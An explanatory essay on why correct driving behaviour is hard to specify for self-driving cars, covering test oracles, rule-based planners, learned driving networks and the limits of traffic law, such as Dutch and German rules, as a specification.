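# Why correct behaviour is hard to specify for self-driving cars, and what testers use instead

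## What is a behavioural specification, and why does testing a self-driving car need one?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. It steers, brakes and accelerates, monitors the road and responds to events on it, and plans and signals manoeuvres. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the law under which EU authorities approve driverless vehicles, excludes trip planning, such as choosing a destination, from its definition of the driving task. Makers design each ADS to drive only within an operational design domain, a set of conditions such as certain roads, weather, speeds and times of day. Under the same law, a vehicle that reaches the edge of this domain must bring itself to a safe stop.

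Most self-driving systems divide the work into stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect data, and perception software identifies objects, lanes and signals in it. A prediction stage then estimates where the moving objects will go, a planning stage picks a manoeuvre and a precise path, and a control stage converts the path into steering and braking commands. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls this layout typical and also describes an "end-to-end" design, in which one learned network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. A vice president of the driverless-taxi company Waymo told Axios that competitors increasingly rely on the single network (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has merged many small models into a few large ones but keeps a separate layer that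 checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). When the modules are separate, a tester can check whether the perception software detected a pedestrian before checking whether the planner responded correctly, but with a single network there may be little to judge except the driving.

A behavioural specification states which vehicle behaviours are acceptable in which situations. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) gives engineers a working definition of it as a consistent set of requirements that lay down which manoeuvres a vehicle may perform under stated conditions. A specification usually permits more than one manoeuvre, and each manoeuvre covers many slightly different paths.

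A specification is complete if it determines whether the car's behaviour is correct in every case, and partial if it does so only in some. "Never hit a pedestrian" is partial because it rules out drives in which the car hits a pedestrian but doesn't determine whether any other drive is correct. A complete specification need only cover the operational design domain, but even that is hard to write, and some researchers have argued that it would amount to recreating a human driver's decision-making. Salem and colleagues point out that developers can never fully define, at design time, the conditions their vehicle will meet, so they have to make assumptions. Suppose a pedestrian is about to step into the road a few metres from a marked crossing. It may be reasonable to assume that an adult will wait for the car to pass, but a child might walk out, believing that the crossing gives right of way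 there too. If the developers wrote the specification with only the adult in mind, the car can satisfy it and still hurt someone.

### Judging a drive

Testing a system means running it and deciding whether it behaved correctly. A test oracle is any means of making that decision. For a program that squares numbers, the oracle is simple arithmetic, which shows that an input of 7 should return 49. Testers often assume that such an oracle is available, which Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022) call the "oracle assumption" in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*. The assumption fails for compilers and search engines, and it fails badly for vehicles. The oracle problem occurs when no test oracle exists or using one takes too many resources. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (2026), a paper on testing automated vehicles in simulation, still describes it as an open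 challenge.

An oracle can miss a fault or raise a false alarm. Definitions from Barr, Harman and colleagues' *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* make these two errors precise. They treat an oracle as a function *D* that takes the record of a test and returns "true" to accept the behaviour or "false" to reject it. For some records it may return nothing. They also define an imaginary oracle *G*, the "ground truth", which is always right. A missed fault is a drive that *D* accepts and *G* rejects, and a false alarm is the reverse. For example, an oracle that rejects drives with hard braking and accepts all others raises a false alarm when the car brakes hard for a child who has run into the road, and misses a fault when the car drives smoothly through a red light.

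Barr and colleagues call an oracle "sound" if it accepts only correct behaviour and "complete" if it accepts all correct behaviour (not the same sense as in "complete specification"). They note that an oracle cannot in general be both. In driving, *G* itself is also in dispute. Everyone agrees on the square of 7, but two careful drivers may disagree about whether a given gap in traffic was big enough.

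One obvious oracle is a human observer, which is how society already certifies human drivers. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) note in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* that a driving examiner applies their own interpretation of the rules and looks for violations of it. No one has to write that interpretation down. But the method needs one examiner for each candidate, and it works because an examiner can learn a good deal about a person from a single short drive.

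Developers of automated vehicles have far more driving to judge than people could watch. They test largely in simulation, where mistakes hurt nobody and testers can create rare events on demand. By February 2026, Waymo (2026) had covered nearly 200 million miles on public roads with no human driver, and billions of miles in virtual worlds. At an average of 30 miles an hour, ten billion miles would take about 333 million hours to drive. A reviewer watching at normal speed for 2,000 hours a year would need about 167,000 years. Reviewers could watch only the moments when something odd happened, but having a machine pick out those moments already requires an oracle of some kind.

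Waymo has built a set of AI models, called the "Critic", to judge its cars' driving. The Critic reviews tens of billions of simulated miles and the millions of road miles that the company's cars cover each week. It flags unsafe and unlawful moves, as well as rough turns and uncomfortable braking. Waymo argues that without a discerning critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". Yet the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one underlying model, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). An error in that model could plausibly affect both the driving and the grading. A learned judge also still needs a specification. Somebody at the company has to decide which driving the Critic should flag, and that decision is a partial specification even if nobody writes it out as rules.

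### What a specification is for

People want a specification for different purposes, and a text that serves one of them can be useless for another.

The designer needs instructions that can be programmed. Under EU law an ADS must "maintain appropriate distances from other road users", and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) now expressly includes deciding whether to overtake among the functions that make up an ADS's task. An engineer cannot program "appropriate" without turning it into a number, a rule for computing one, or a large set of examples from which a network can learn. The software must also output a steering angle and a speed at every moment, whether or not anyone foresaw the situation.

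A tester has an easier job because they look at a finished drive, know how it ended and, in a simulator, know exactly where every other road user was. They can also decline to judge. If a car hits a cyclist it had ample time to avoid, the rule "do not hit cyclists" is enough to expose the fault, and it can be checked across millions of drives with almost no effort. Some requirements in the EU regulation suit this kind of checking very well. For example, where no specific traffic rule applies, a vehicle meant to carry standing passengers must keep its combined horizontal acceleration within 2.4 metres per second squared, except in emergencies and similar situations, so a computer can compare the recorded motion with that limit.

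A partial specification such as "do not hit cyclists" can be good enough for finding faults while leaving almost everything about how to drive undecided. It is inadequate as an instruction to a designer, because a car that never leaves its parking space obeys it. Passing the check shows only that the car avoided one kind of fault on that drive.

Authorities and courts use specifications to decide whether to approve a vehicle or who is to blame. In the 2022 regulation, the European Commission defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This definition concerns many journeys taken together, so an authority might apply it without judging any single manoeuvre. For automated parking, the 2026 amendment lists test scenarios and leaves the approval authority to set the pass and fail criteria. In June,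 UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the adoption of the first global regulations for ADSs, which put less weight on such criteria. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitoring in service than on strict test methods.

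Blame concerns a single event and covers less than good driving does. Sogokon and colleagues report the criticism that a well-known set of formal rules from the company Mobileye focuses on making sure that the automated vehicle does not cause an accident, rather than on avoiding accidents altogether. A car could follow such rules and be blameless, yet still get into an accident that a more cautious driver would have foreseen.

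### A slow cyclist and a solid line

Correct behaviour is hard to define even when the situation is ordinary and the rules are clear. For example, an ego vehicle (the vehicle whose behaviour is being judged) might come up behind a cyclist riding at 8 miles an hour on a narrow British road. Two white lines run down the middle of the road, and the one nearer the car is solid.

*The Highway Code*, the official guide for road users in Britain, advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when they pass a cyclist at up to 30 miles an hour. Say the lane is 3 metres wide, the rider's outer elbow is 1 metre from the edge of the road, and the car is 1.8 metres wide. The rider's space, the gap and the car add up to 4.3 metres, so the car has to go about 1.3 metres over the centre line. Rule 165 forbids overtaking across a solid line but refers to Rule 129, which lets a driver cross to overtake a cyclist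 travelling at 10 miles an hour or less if this is necessary and the road is clear.

How much road has to be clear? Suppose the car holds 30 miles an hour while it passes and has to gain 30 metres on the cyclist between pulling out and pulling back in. That takes about three seconds, during which the car covers some 41 metres. An oncoming car at 40 miles an hour would cover 55 metres in the same time. The two would meet just as the manoeuvre ended if they started a little under 100 metres apart. Any sensible driver wants a margin on top of that, but Rule 129 contains no figure for it, and the margin ought to grow if the road is wet or the cyclist is wobbling. With these assumptions, the acceptable responses look roughly like this:

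| Situation | Stay behind the cyclist | Cross the line and pass |
|---|---|---|
| 8 mph, 300 metres of empty straight road in view | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 8 mph, blind bend 60 metres ahead | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| 8 mph, oncoming car 130 metres away | Acceptable | Arguable |
| 12 mph, 300 metres of empty straight road in view | Acceptable | Against the rules |

Squeezing past inside the lane is wrong in every row, because a driver who cannot leave the recommended gap should wait behind (Rule 163, reproduced in Cycling UK's *Changes to the Highway Code*).

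An oracle that accepted only staying behind, the response that always looks safe to call correct in the table, would never approve a dangerous overtake, but it would raise a false alarm at every proper one. Staying behind can also cause problems on the road. In the motoring column *Can you overtake cyclists on double white lines?* (Ross, 2023), a reader described keeping to the lines behind cyclists while long queues built up and other drivers crossed anyway. This is one man's account, but most people who drive on country roads will recognise it. A car that follows a cyclist for three miles, past one empty straight after another, has broken no rule about the line. The drivers stuck behind it would probably still say it had driven incorrectly, and one of them may try to pass both the car and the cyclist at a worse moment.

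So "correct" here means a set of behaviours, which grows or shrinks with the sight line, the oncoming traffic, the cyclist's speed and what local drivers tolerate. In another country it would also depend on another rule. Even for a single cyclist on one kind of road, a full specification would have to define how much margin to leave for oncoming cars, how long the car can wait behind the cyclist before it obstructs traffic, and much else.

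Testers mostly do not try to specify correct behaviour in full. A property-based oracle checks every drive against general conditions, such as that the car never touches the cyclist. A scenario-based oracle sets pass criteria for a described traffic situation. For example, a tester might require any car that overtakes under the conditions in the first row of the table to leave a gap of 1.5 metres. A relation-based oracle checks how the outcomes of two or more runs relate, without knowing the right outcome of any of them. In metamorphic testing, for instance, a tester could change the colour of the cyclist's jacket and expect the car to drive as before.

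## Why is it hard to write down how people drive?

Testers would not need substitutes if someone could write a full specification of correct driving. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) discussed this problem in the paper that introduced DeepTest, a tool for finding errors in neural networks that steer a car from camera images. In their introduction, they call writing such a specification by hand "infeasible" because it involves "mimicking the logic of a human driver". They later call the same task "challenging" when they explain how the tool judges a network's steering. Testers will always need substitutes if the task is infeasible, but enough engineers with enough time might finish it if it is only challenging.

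Tian and colleagues did not test this claim. They used it to motivate their method, which compares a network's steering on altered versions of the same image. Other researchers repeated the claim in 2019, also without testing it. The reasoning behind it takes up one sentence, and a fuller version would go roughly as follows. Nobody can list all the situations that arise on open roads, and drivers handle them partly through skill that they cannot put into words. Several responses to a situation are usually acceptable, depending on what other road users expect. Any written rule will also contain words like "pedestrian" or "lane", which people apply by eye and which have no written definition that a computer could use.

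Engineers have tried to write down how people drive by building rule-based behaviour planners, software that picks a car's next manoeuvre using rules written by hand. Their experience is probably the closest thing to a test of the claim that driving is hard to write down.

### Situations nobody listed

*Expert System and a Rule Set Development Method for Urban Behaviour Planning* (Bouchard, 2020) describes a planner that drove a modified Lincoln MKZ for 110 kilometres on public roads in Waterloo, Canada. It chose among seven manoeuvres, such as following the car ahead, yielding, overtaking and making an emergency stop. Each rule pairs a set of conditions with a manoeuvre, and at every step the software picks the most cautious manoeuvre whose conditions hold. Of the planner's 75 rules, 30 only checked whether the incoming data made sense. Bouchard concludes that a car can drive freely in a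 city with as few as 45 rules.

That is only limited evidence against Tian and colleagues, because the route consisted of two-lane commercial roads with ordinary junctions and parked cars, and the safety driver had to intervene 58 times, about once every 1.9 kilometres. In the introduction, Bouchard blames all of these interventions on noisy perception and the lidar's short range rather than the planner. But the evaluation chapter lists other causes too, including situations outside the operational design domain and deadlocks at junctions, where noisy data and a cautious design together kept the car from moving.

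Writing the rules also took more work than their number suggests. The overtaking rule alone had 21 alternative sets of conditions, and the planner came with 685 tests, each pairing a situation with the manoeuvre the car should choose. Bouchard writes that developers rarely know in advance which situations a planner must support, so they have to adjust it case by case.

Bouchard's stop sign example shows how such an adjustment works. One rule makes the car slow to a halt at the line when it does not have precedence, and another lets it drive on at 50 km/h when it does. A car that gains precedence while it is still rolling will therefore go through without stopping. The engineer adds a test for this case, with "stop" as the right answer, and a program searches for a rule that passes it. The program first tries the obvious rule, "at a stop sign, stop". Even with only three rules, this one overrides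 the rule for driving on, because stopping is the more cautious manoeuvre, and the car would wait at the line forever. The program then tries extra conditions until it finds a rule that passes every test: stop if the car is at a stop sign and has not yet made a full stop.

*Spatial Intelligence of a Self-driving Car and Rule-Based Decision Making* (Kikot, 2023) reports a similar experience at Sber Automotive Technologies, a Russian company with about 300 vehicles. Most of the company's rules came from incidents that its quality-assurance staff had reported. Every change to the planner has to pass ten basic simulated scenarios without a collision, and then the staff take the car on an hour-long drive through the city and note anything odd. A few thousand more simulations help them find rare faults. Researchers are still looking for better ways to maintain such rule sets. *Towards Neuro-symbolic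 Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* describes a 2026 pipeline that derives rules from legal and safety principles and checks each new rule for consistency before adding it, but so far the pipeline is a proof of concept with two driving scenarios.

*AUTO-DISCERN* (2021) lists 35 commonsense driving rules and maintains that people do not use very many. The list can be short because most of the difficulty is in defining the terms its rules use. One rule tells the car to move to the left lane if an obstacle other than a car lies within *x* metres and the left lane is clear enough for the manoeuvre. Few drivers would disagree with that, but the rule gives no value for *x*, and whether a lane is "clear" depends on how fast the next car in it is approaching and whether its driver is likely to slow down.

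A restricted operational design domain shortens the list too. PDM-Lite, a hand-written driver for the simulator CARLA, completes every scenario in a public benchmark, according to *PlanRL* (2026). It identifies the type of scenario it is in and applies rules tailored to that type. This is possible because the benchmark has a fixed set of scenarios, and such rule-based drivers often also read the positions of other road users straight from the simulator. An operator of real cars can rule out snow and motorways but can't control who steps off the kerb. Bouchard's planner made emergency stops at the edge of its domain, which is a sensible way to keep a rule set small but may disrupt other drivers.

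Another way to shorten the list is to write down skills instead of situations. AVSC (2021), an industry consortium for automated vehicles, published a best practice that sets out basic driving behaviours and ways to derive measurements for them. The consortium presents these behaviours as a starting point for further assessment, because drivers use them in a vast number of possible scenarios.

On this evidence, "infeasible" is too strong a word for a small domain where the car may stop whenever it meets something new. The evidence against it is much weaker for open roads, and nothing in Bouchard's or Kikot's accounts suggests that new cases eventually stop appearing.

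### Skill without words

Some driving skill is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot fully describe it. Kikot gives the example of a car that overtakes and pulls in ahead, leaving too short a gap. Human drivers let the gap grow again gradually. Sber's software had spent a year in city traffic before the company tried it on fast highways, where it braked each time another vehicle overtook, to restore the gap faster than a person would. The team took a few months to build and test a new speed controller. In the meantime, it set the fleet to ignore any car ahead that was going sufficiently faster than the self-driving car and was not slowing down.

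Writing a rule for meeting an oncoming car on a private road with no centre line was harder than it looks. The engineers first treated the other car as an obstacle covering all the paths it might take. This failed partly because the other driver usually, but not always, moves over too. A car should also shift towards its own edge for an oncoming vehicle even when there isn't room to pass, whereas it has no reason to steer for a parked car it cannot get around. The rule that finally worked places an imaginary strip-shaped obstacle along the left border of the drivable area, just narrow enough to leave the car a path.

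The engineers presumably knew how to drive past an oncoming car, but they worked out a description of how they did it only by watching the software fail. This suggests that people can often state a driving rule once they have seen a car break it, but can't list all the rules beforehand.

The rules that work may also not resemble how drivers think. Another of Sber's rules adds 25 centimetres to the size of every obstacle more than 12 metres away. No driver thinks like this, but the rule makes the car slow down before a tight gap, which gives it time to measure the gap and then drive through if there is room, much as a careful person would. So engineers can sometimes copy what a driver does without recreating the driver's logic, a possibility that Tian and colleagues' argument does not account for.

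Regulators often refer to a human operator's skill instead of specifying correct behaviour. Some aviation requirements, for example, mention what a pilot with a certain level of skill can do, and Sogokon and colleagues report that such requirements cannot currently be expressed in formal logic.

### What counts as acceptable

There is usually more than one acceptable way to drive. Tian and colleagues point out that an image usually has no single correct steering angle, because a car can safely tolerate small variations. Hand-written planners differ by much more. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) compares three of them in the same simulated scenes. The first sets the car's speed from the distance and speed of the car in front. The second adds a rule for changing lanes that tries to keep the resulting braking low. The third generates several possible paths, discards those that fail checks on safety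 and progress, and scores the rest. The three sometimes made clearly different choices at the same moment, and none was good enough everywhere to serve as the expert.

There can be several acceptable ways to drive in the same situation. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so a planner that keeps a one-second gap follows at about 14 metres and one that keeps a two-second gap follows at about 28. Many people drive at either distance.

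This variety makes it harder to define "the logic of a human driver", but it helps anyone who only wants a specification. Specification writers have a maxim that "good specifications specify little". For example, the specification for a sorting program only requires the output to contain the same items as the input, in order, so programs that sort in quite different ways can all satisfy it. Similarly, a behavioural specification could set limits on acceptable driving without reproducing any driver's thinking.

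*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) gives a small example in which a car has to cross a double solid line to avoid a collision. Four rules are enough to pick the better path, as long as someone ranks them. The rules cover lane boundaries, clearance, path length and whether an obstacle blocks the path, and none of them specifies how to steer.

Tian and colleagues' wording does not separate a description of good driving from a program that drives, and the sorting example shows that the description can be far shorter. But people disagree about what counts as acceptable driving, whereas correct sorting is exactly defined. Salem and colleagues note that passengers may want the car to stop for pedestrians only when a collision is imminent, while pedestrians may want it to slow down early to respect their right of way. *Reasons and Principles for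 Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) describes how conflicts between values or interests often leave it unclear what an automated vehicle should do. Developers and regulators have proposed guiding principles such as "roadmanship", which covers driving safely, not creating hazards and responding well to them. The term is a fair name for what a specification should capture, but a tester cannot use it to judge a drive without already knowing what good roadmanship looks like.

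The limits also change with what other people expect. A car that stops whenever a pedestrian is in the way will make no progress, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part I* (2020) concludes that an automated vehicle has to predict how pedestrians will react to its movements and choose those movements accordingly. But pedestrians also choose their movements based on how they expect cars to react. If they learn that a certain kind of car always stops, some will no longer wait for it to pass, and a specification based on their earlier behaviour will be out of date.

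Kikot writes that automated vehicles sometimes create dangerous situations because they are too hesitant when two vehicles have to settle who goes first. Sber tried a rule that lets the car ignore another vehicle if the car will reach the point where their paths cross at least two seconds sooner. The team tested this on a closed track, where the car had to turn left through dense oncoming traffic and every fifth oncoming driver stopped to let it through. The rule improved the outcome in 30 of 260 cases. Kikot calls it controversial and warns that indiscriminate use may be dangerous. The two-second figure is a judgement about how other drivers will react, and the right figure may differ between cities. A lecture in Caltech's *Behavior Specifications* (2020) lists local driving culture, along with law and ethics, among the sources of a specification, so that other road users can predict what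 the car will do.

Even a tester who knows how a drive ended cannot always tell whether the self-driving car behaved correctly. If the car turned across oncoming traffic without a collision, the gap may have been big enough, or an oncoming driver may have braked to avoid a crash. The tester then has to decide how much braking it is fair to expect from other drivers.

### Lanes, pedestrians and other undefined words

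Even a driving rule that everyone accepts can depend on words that are hard to define. Botham and Ellims (2020), in *Issues with Rules for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, ask "what is a 'lane'?" to show how difficult it is to define a system's behaviour in terms that a human would understand. On a freshly painted motorway, the painted lines are enough to define a lane. They give the wrong answer at roadworks where yellow lines run across the old white ones, or on a residential street where parked cars leave room for a single vehicle. Drivers in these places still agree fairly well about where to drive, by looking at the whole scene.

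The word "pedestrian" is just as hard to define. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. An engineer might write "person" instead, but that includes everyone in a car or on a bus. Each fix leaves another case to handle, much as it does with driving rules.

A formal language does not remove the difficulty. An engineer can write a precise logical formula that requires the car to stop for every pedestrian on a crossing, but the system receives an array of pixels, and the symbol for "pedestrian" has no definition in pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this the grounding problem. One of its suggestions is to use a specification language closer to the input, such as a model that describes an object as a set of parts that can shift relative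 to one another. Researchers have used such models successfully to detect pedestrians.

Engineers mostly specify how well the system must detect pedestrians and rely on examples to define "pedestrian". *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) says that such a requirement may have to cover the person's pose, movement, activity and clothing, how much of the person is hidden, the light and the crowd density. The requirement should also give a detection range and limits on uncertainty and delay, which vary with the scenario.

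*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency braking system, sets numerical requirements. When radar has detected an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, the system must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, and it may miss no more than 7% of those within 50 metres. It must also place a pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position. A tester can check all of this by counting, but to count the misses, someone must first label the pedestrians in the images. In a simulator, nobody has to label them by hand, because whoever built the virtual world has already decided which objects count as pedestrians.

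For this reason, the white paper on certified systems treats the dataset as part of the specification, so it must be correct, complete and representative. A dataset can include wheelchairs without anybody defining them. However, nobody can check a million labelled images for omissions as they would a page of requirements. If the dataset contains no one on crutches, that gap may stay hidden until a car encounters such a person.

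Words about intentions are even harder to define. Drivers brake for someone who is about to cross, but not for someone who is just walking nearby. Sber replaced this judgement with a geometric rule. The software ignored pedestrians whose predicted path ran into a marked area under the car, on the assumption that they would not step in front of it. The first area was too large, and the car ignored a pedestrian it should have reacted to. The engineers made the area smaller, but the car then braked for someone it could safely have ignored, so they extended the area at the sides. The final shape fits the cases the team had seen, but it doesn't define "about to cross".

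### Learning from recorded driving

Engineers can avoid writing much of this down by training a network on recordings of people driving. In imitation learning, the network receives sensor data from a recorded drive and predicts what the driver did. Training then adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to the driver's actions, without anyone having to explain why the driver took them. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach back to ALVINN and Nvidia's DAVE-2, networks that turned sensor data directly into control commands. Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further than Waymo towards a single learned network.

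Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has defended the change with an argument very close to that of Tian and colleagues. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* quotes him as writing that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult", and he thinks it is easier to learn them from data. His example is a car choosing between driving through a large puddle and briefly entering the oncoming lane. Entering that lane is usually a bad idea, but in this case the car had a long enough view to confirm that it was empty. Teslarati quotes him as calling such choices "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophers' puzzle about a runaway tram. A hand-written planner would need a rule that weighs the depth of the water against the length of clear road, whereas a network can learn a similar trade-off from drivers who have faced the choice.

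Current systems still use hand-written rules. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) cites work on a rule-based planner which found that simple rules, such as following the centre of the lane and avoiding collisions, were still valuable in complex scenes where learned planners struggled. Rules now often serve as a filter as well. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) reports that learned planners do not explicitly include traffic law in their training objectives, so they typically comply only implicitly, or because a separate step screens the paths the network proposes.

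A learned planner is easier to build than a hand-written one, but its behaviour is harder to judge. Kikot notes that when a hand-written planner misbehaves, an engineer can say which rule did or did not work as expected. The rules also record what the engineers wanted, so a reviewer can challenge them before the car moves. A trained network has no such list of rules. *TrafficSignBench* adds that violations become harder to detect and correct when a learned planner meets conditions unlike those in its training data.

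Recordings of human drivers make a poor oracle, because a network can drive acceptably without matching what the human did. If the driver followed at 14 metres and the network follows at 28, the network would get a poor score for driving that most people would accept. Xu and colleagues point out that recorded drivers may also have driven badly, and that dangerous events are rare in the data. Small errors also add up. If the network drifts half a metre to the left, it gets a view of the road that the human driver never had, and the recording doesn't show what to do from there.

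Partly for these reasons, a good score on recorded data often doesn't predict good driving, and researchers increasingly test networks in simulators, where each action changes what happens next. A simulator can show that the car swung around the puddle and how close the nearest oncoming vehicle came, but not whether that was close enough to count as a mistake. Developers who trained a network so that they wouldn't have to write a specification therefore still need at least part of one to test it.

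## Why can the traffic code not serve as the specification?

A tester could use the traffic code as the behavioural specification and fail any drive that breaks one of its rules. Lawmakers have already written the code, courts have applied it for decades, and every learner driver has to study it. In 2017, Henry Prakken, a researcher in artificial intelligence and law, examined what Dutch traffic law would demand of a driverless car. Later attempts to program traffic rules build on his study, including the one in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022).

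In some ways traffic law is unusually well suited to serve as a specification. Nearly all the Dutch rules are in two texts, the Road Traffic Act 1994 and the subordinate Traffic Rules and Signs Regulations 1990. They are manageable in size and change less often than tax or immigration law. They also apply to a fairly closed and predictable world. Drivers have to coordinate safely and quickly, so most of the rules prescribe concrete actions for particular situations. Only one article depends on the driver's state of mind, which helps testers because a recorded drive contains positions and speeds but no intentions.

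Dutch courts also accept few excuses. A driver's liability depends mostly on whether they broke a rule and, in some cases, on whether harm followed. A program that checked only the concrete rules would therefore probably give the same result as a court in most everyday cases.

### "As much as possible"

Some articles are much less concrete because they use terms with open texture, meaning that the wording does not settle how the terms apply to new cases. Article 3 of the Regulations requires drivers to keep to the right "as much as possible". A car that followed this literally would scrape along the kerb and swerve into every gap between parked vehicles. Prakken reads it as keeping as far right as is reasonable in the traffic, so a programmer must still work out what is reasonable. Other articles with such terms allow drivers to sound the horn only to avert danger and to use the hard shoulder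 only in an emergency.

Article 68 requires a driver to stop at a yellow light unless the car is so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. Suppose a car approaches at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, and takes half a second to react. It needs about 39 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 m/s², and about 26 metres if it brakes firmly, at 5 m/s². A car 45 metres from the line when the light changes should clearly stop, and one 15 metres away can clearly go on. At 32 metres, whether the car should stop depends on how hard it is reasonable to brake, and perhaps on how closely another car is following, but the article gives no figure for either.

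Prakken points out that a developer does not need the full legal meaning of such a term, only a policy that complies with it. For example, the developer might program the car to stop whenever firm braking is enough. The tester has a harder job, because other developers will choose other policies and the tester has to decide which of those also comply.

A tester can handle this by giving no verdict in doubtful cases. Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues formalised German rules for highway driving with a carmaker and a law firm, as they report in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022). They wrote two versions of each rule, one that is true only if the car has certainly obeyed the rule and one that is true only if the car has certainly broken it. If a tester did the same for the yellow light,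 a car that drove on from 45 metres would fail, one that drove on from 15 metres would pass, and one that drove on from 32 metres would get no verdict.

The German rule on following distance shows why Westhofen and colleagues needed two versions. The gap must "generally" be large enough to stop in if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Vehicles in a convoy and cars moving off after a wait in traffic are exceptions, but nobody can list all the exceptions. Westhofen and colleagues formalised 111 rules, 62% of them completely. The others depend on terms that they could define only partly or not at all, and about half of those terms are vague in the law itself.

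Some articles of the Dutch traffic code are clear to a person but require a car to recognise unusual things. Article 16 forbids drivers to cut across military columns and motorised funeral processions, and Article 49 requires them to give way to people who move with difficulty. Defining "funeral procession" for a computer is at least as hard as defining "pedestrian".

### Exceptions and conflicts

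Traffic rules often conflict, and for most conflicts Dutch law fixes which rule prevails.

| Conflict | What prevails | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A traffic sign and a general rule | The sign | Article 63 |
| A temporary sign and a permanent one | The temporary sign | Article 63a |
| Two speed limits | The lower limit | Article 63b |
| A traffic light and a sign about priority | The light | Article 64 |
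| An authorised official's instruction and a sign or rule | The instruction | Article 84 |

Article 14, for example, forbids drivers to block a junction, but a car must stop on one if a police officer orders it to, because Article 84 gives priority to the officer's instruction.

The statutes do not settle every conflict between their rules. Article 54 requires anyone carrying out a special manoeuvre, such as reversing or changing lanes, to give way to all other traffic. But under the general rule for junctions, drivers give way to traffic from the right. A car that reverses into a junction from the right would have priority under the general rule but not under Article 54. The Dutch Supreme Court decided in 2002 that Article 54 prevails, but an engineer working only from the statutes would not have found that answer.

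A programmer can write known exceptions into the rule itself. Article 3 then becomes "keep to the rightmost lane, unless the car is in a motorway traffic jam or an official directs it elsewhere". Alternatively, the programmer can leave the general rule unchanged and use a defeasible logic, in which a rule applies unless a stronger one overrides it. Prakken regards the problem of reasoning with ranked rules as essentially solved. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues apply a logic of this kind to Queensland's overtaking rules, distinguishing what drivers must do, must not do and may do. Rulebooks also rank driving rules, including rules from outside the law.

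Both methods work only for exceptions that somebody has thought of. Prakken notes that a program cannot recognise the need for a new exception unless someone has described it in specific terms.

### The ban on danger and obstruction

One Dutch rule creates exceptions that nobody can list in advance. Article 5 of the Act forbids behaviour that causes or may cause danger on the road, or that impedes or may impede other traffic. It covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule mentions. Because the Act outranks the Regulations, Article 5 also overrides a specific rule whenever following that rule would lead to danger or obstruction. An oracle that checked only the specific rules would therefore miss illegal driving that breaks none of them, and raise false alarms when a car legally departs from one.

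The two aims of Article 5 can also conflict, as Google found in November 2015. A police officer in Mountain View, California, stopped a Google self-driving car doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone after seeing cars stack up behind it on a major road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A first for Google's self-driving car* (2015). The officer did not write a ticket. Google had capped its prototypes at 25 mph for safety reasons, according to a company post that Fortune (2015) reproduced.

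An oracle that compared the car's speed with the limit would have passed this drive. The car was also allowed on that road, according to a police statement in Inverse's *Google's Driverless Car Is Pulled Over for Driving Too Slowly*. The police referred to section 22400(a) of the California Vehicle Code, which forbids driving so slowly as to block the "normal and reasonable movement of traffic". The section allows a low speed where it is necessary for safe operation, and Google could have argued that its speed cap was necessary. The police issued no ticket, so no court had to decide whether it was. Prakken thinks the same behaviour would have violated Article 5 in the Netherlands.

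Liability law puts further demands on drivers. Under Article 185 of the Act, the owner of a motor vehicle has to pay for harm to pedestrians and cyclists unless the owner can prove force majeure, meaning that the accident was beyond the driver's control. Courts seldom accept this defence, and almost never when the victim is under 14. A technical defect does not count. Neither does a pedestrian suddenly crossing the road, because drivers should expect such mistakes. Article 185 does not require the driver to have broken a traffic rule, so the owner could be liable even if the car obeyed all of them. A specification that covered this liability would have to define how much carelessness by other people a car should allow for.

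### Lawful driving and accepted driving

People routinely break some traffic rules without anyone objecting. Prakken gives the examples of a driver in a line of cars that are all going a few miles an hour over the limit, and a driver who checks that nothing is coming and then passes a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden. He concludes that a car's behaviour should be "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed", meaning that the law should be one factor in what the car does, not the only one. Social convention, the purpose of the trip and common sense are also factors, and they sometimes outweigh the law. The car still has to work out what the law requires so that it can detect when it is departing from it.

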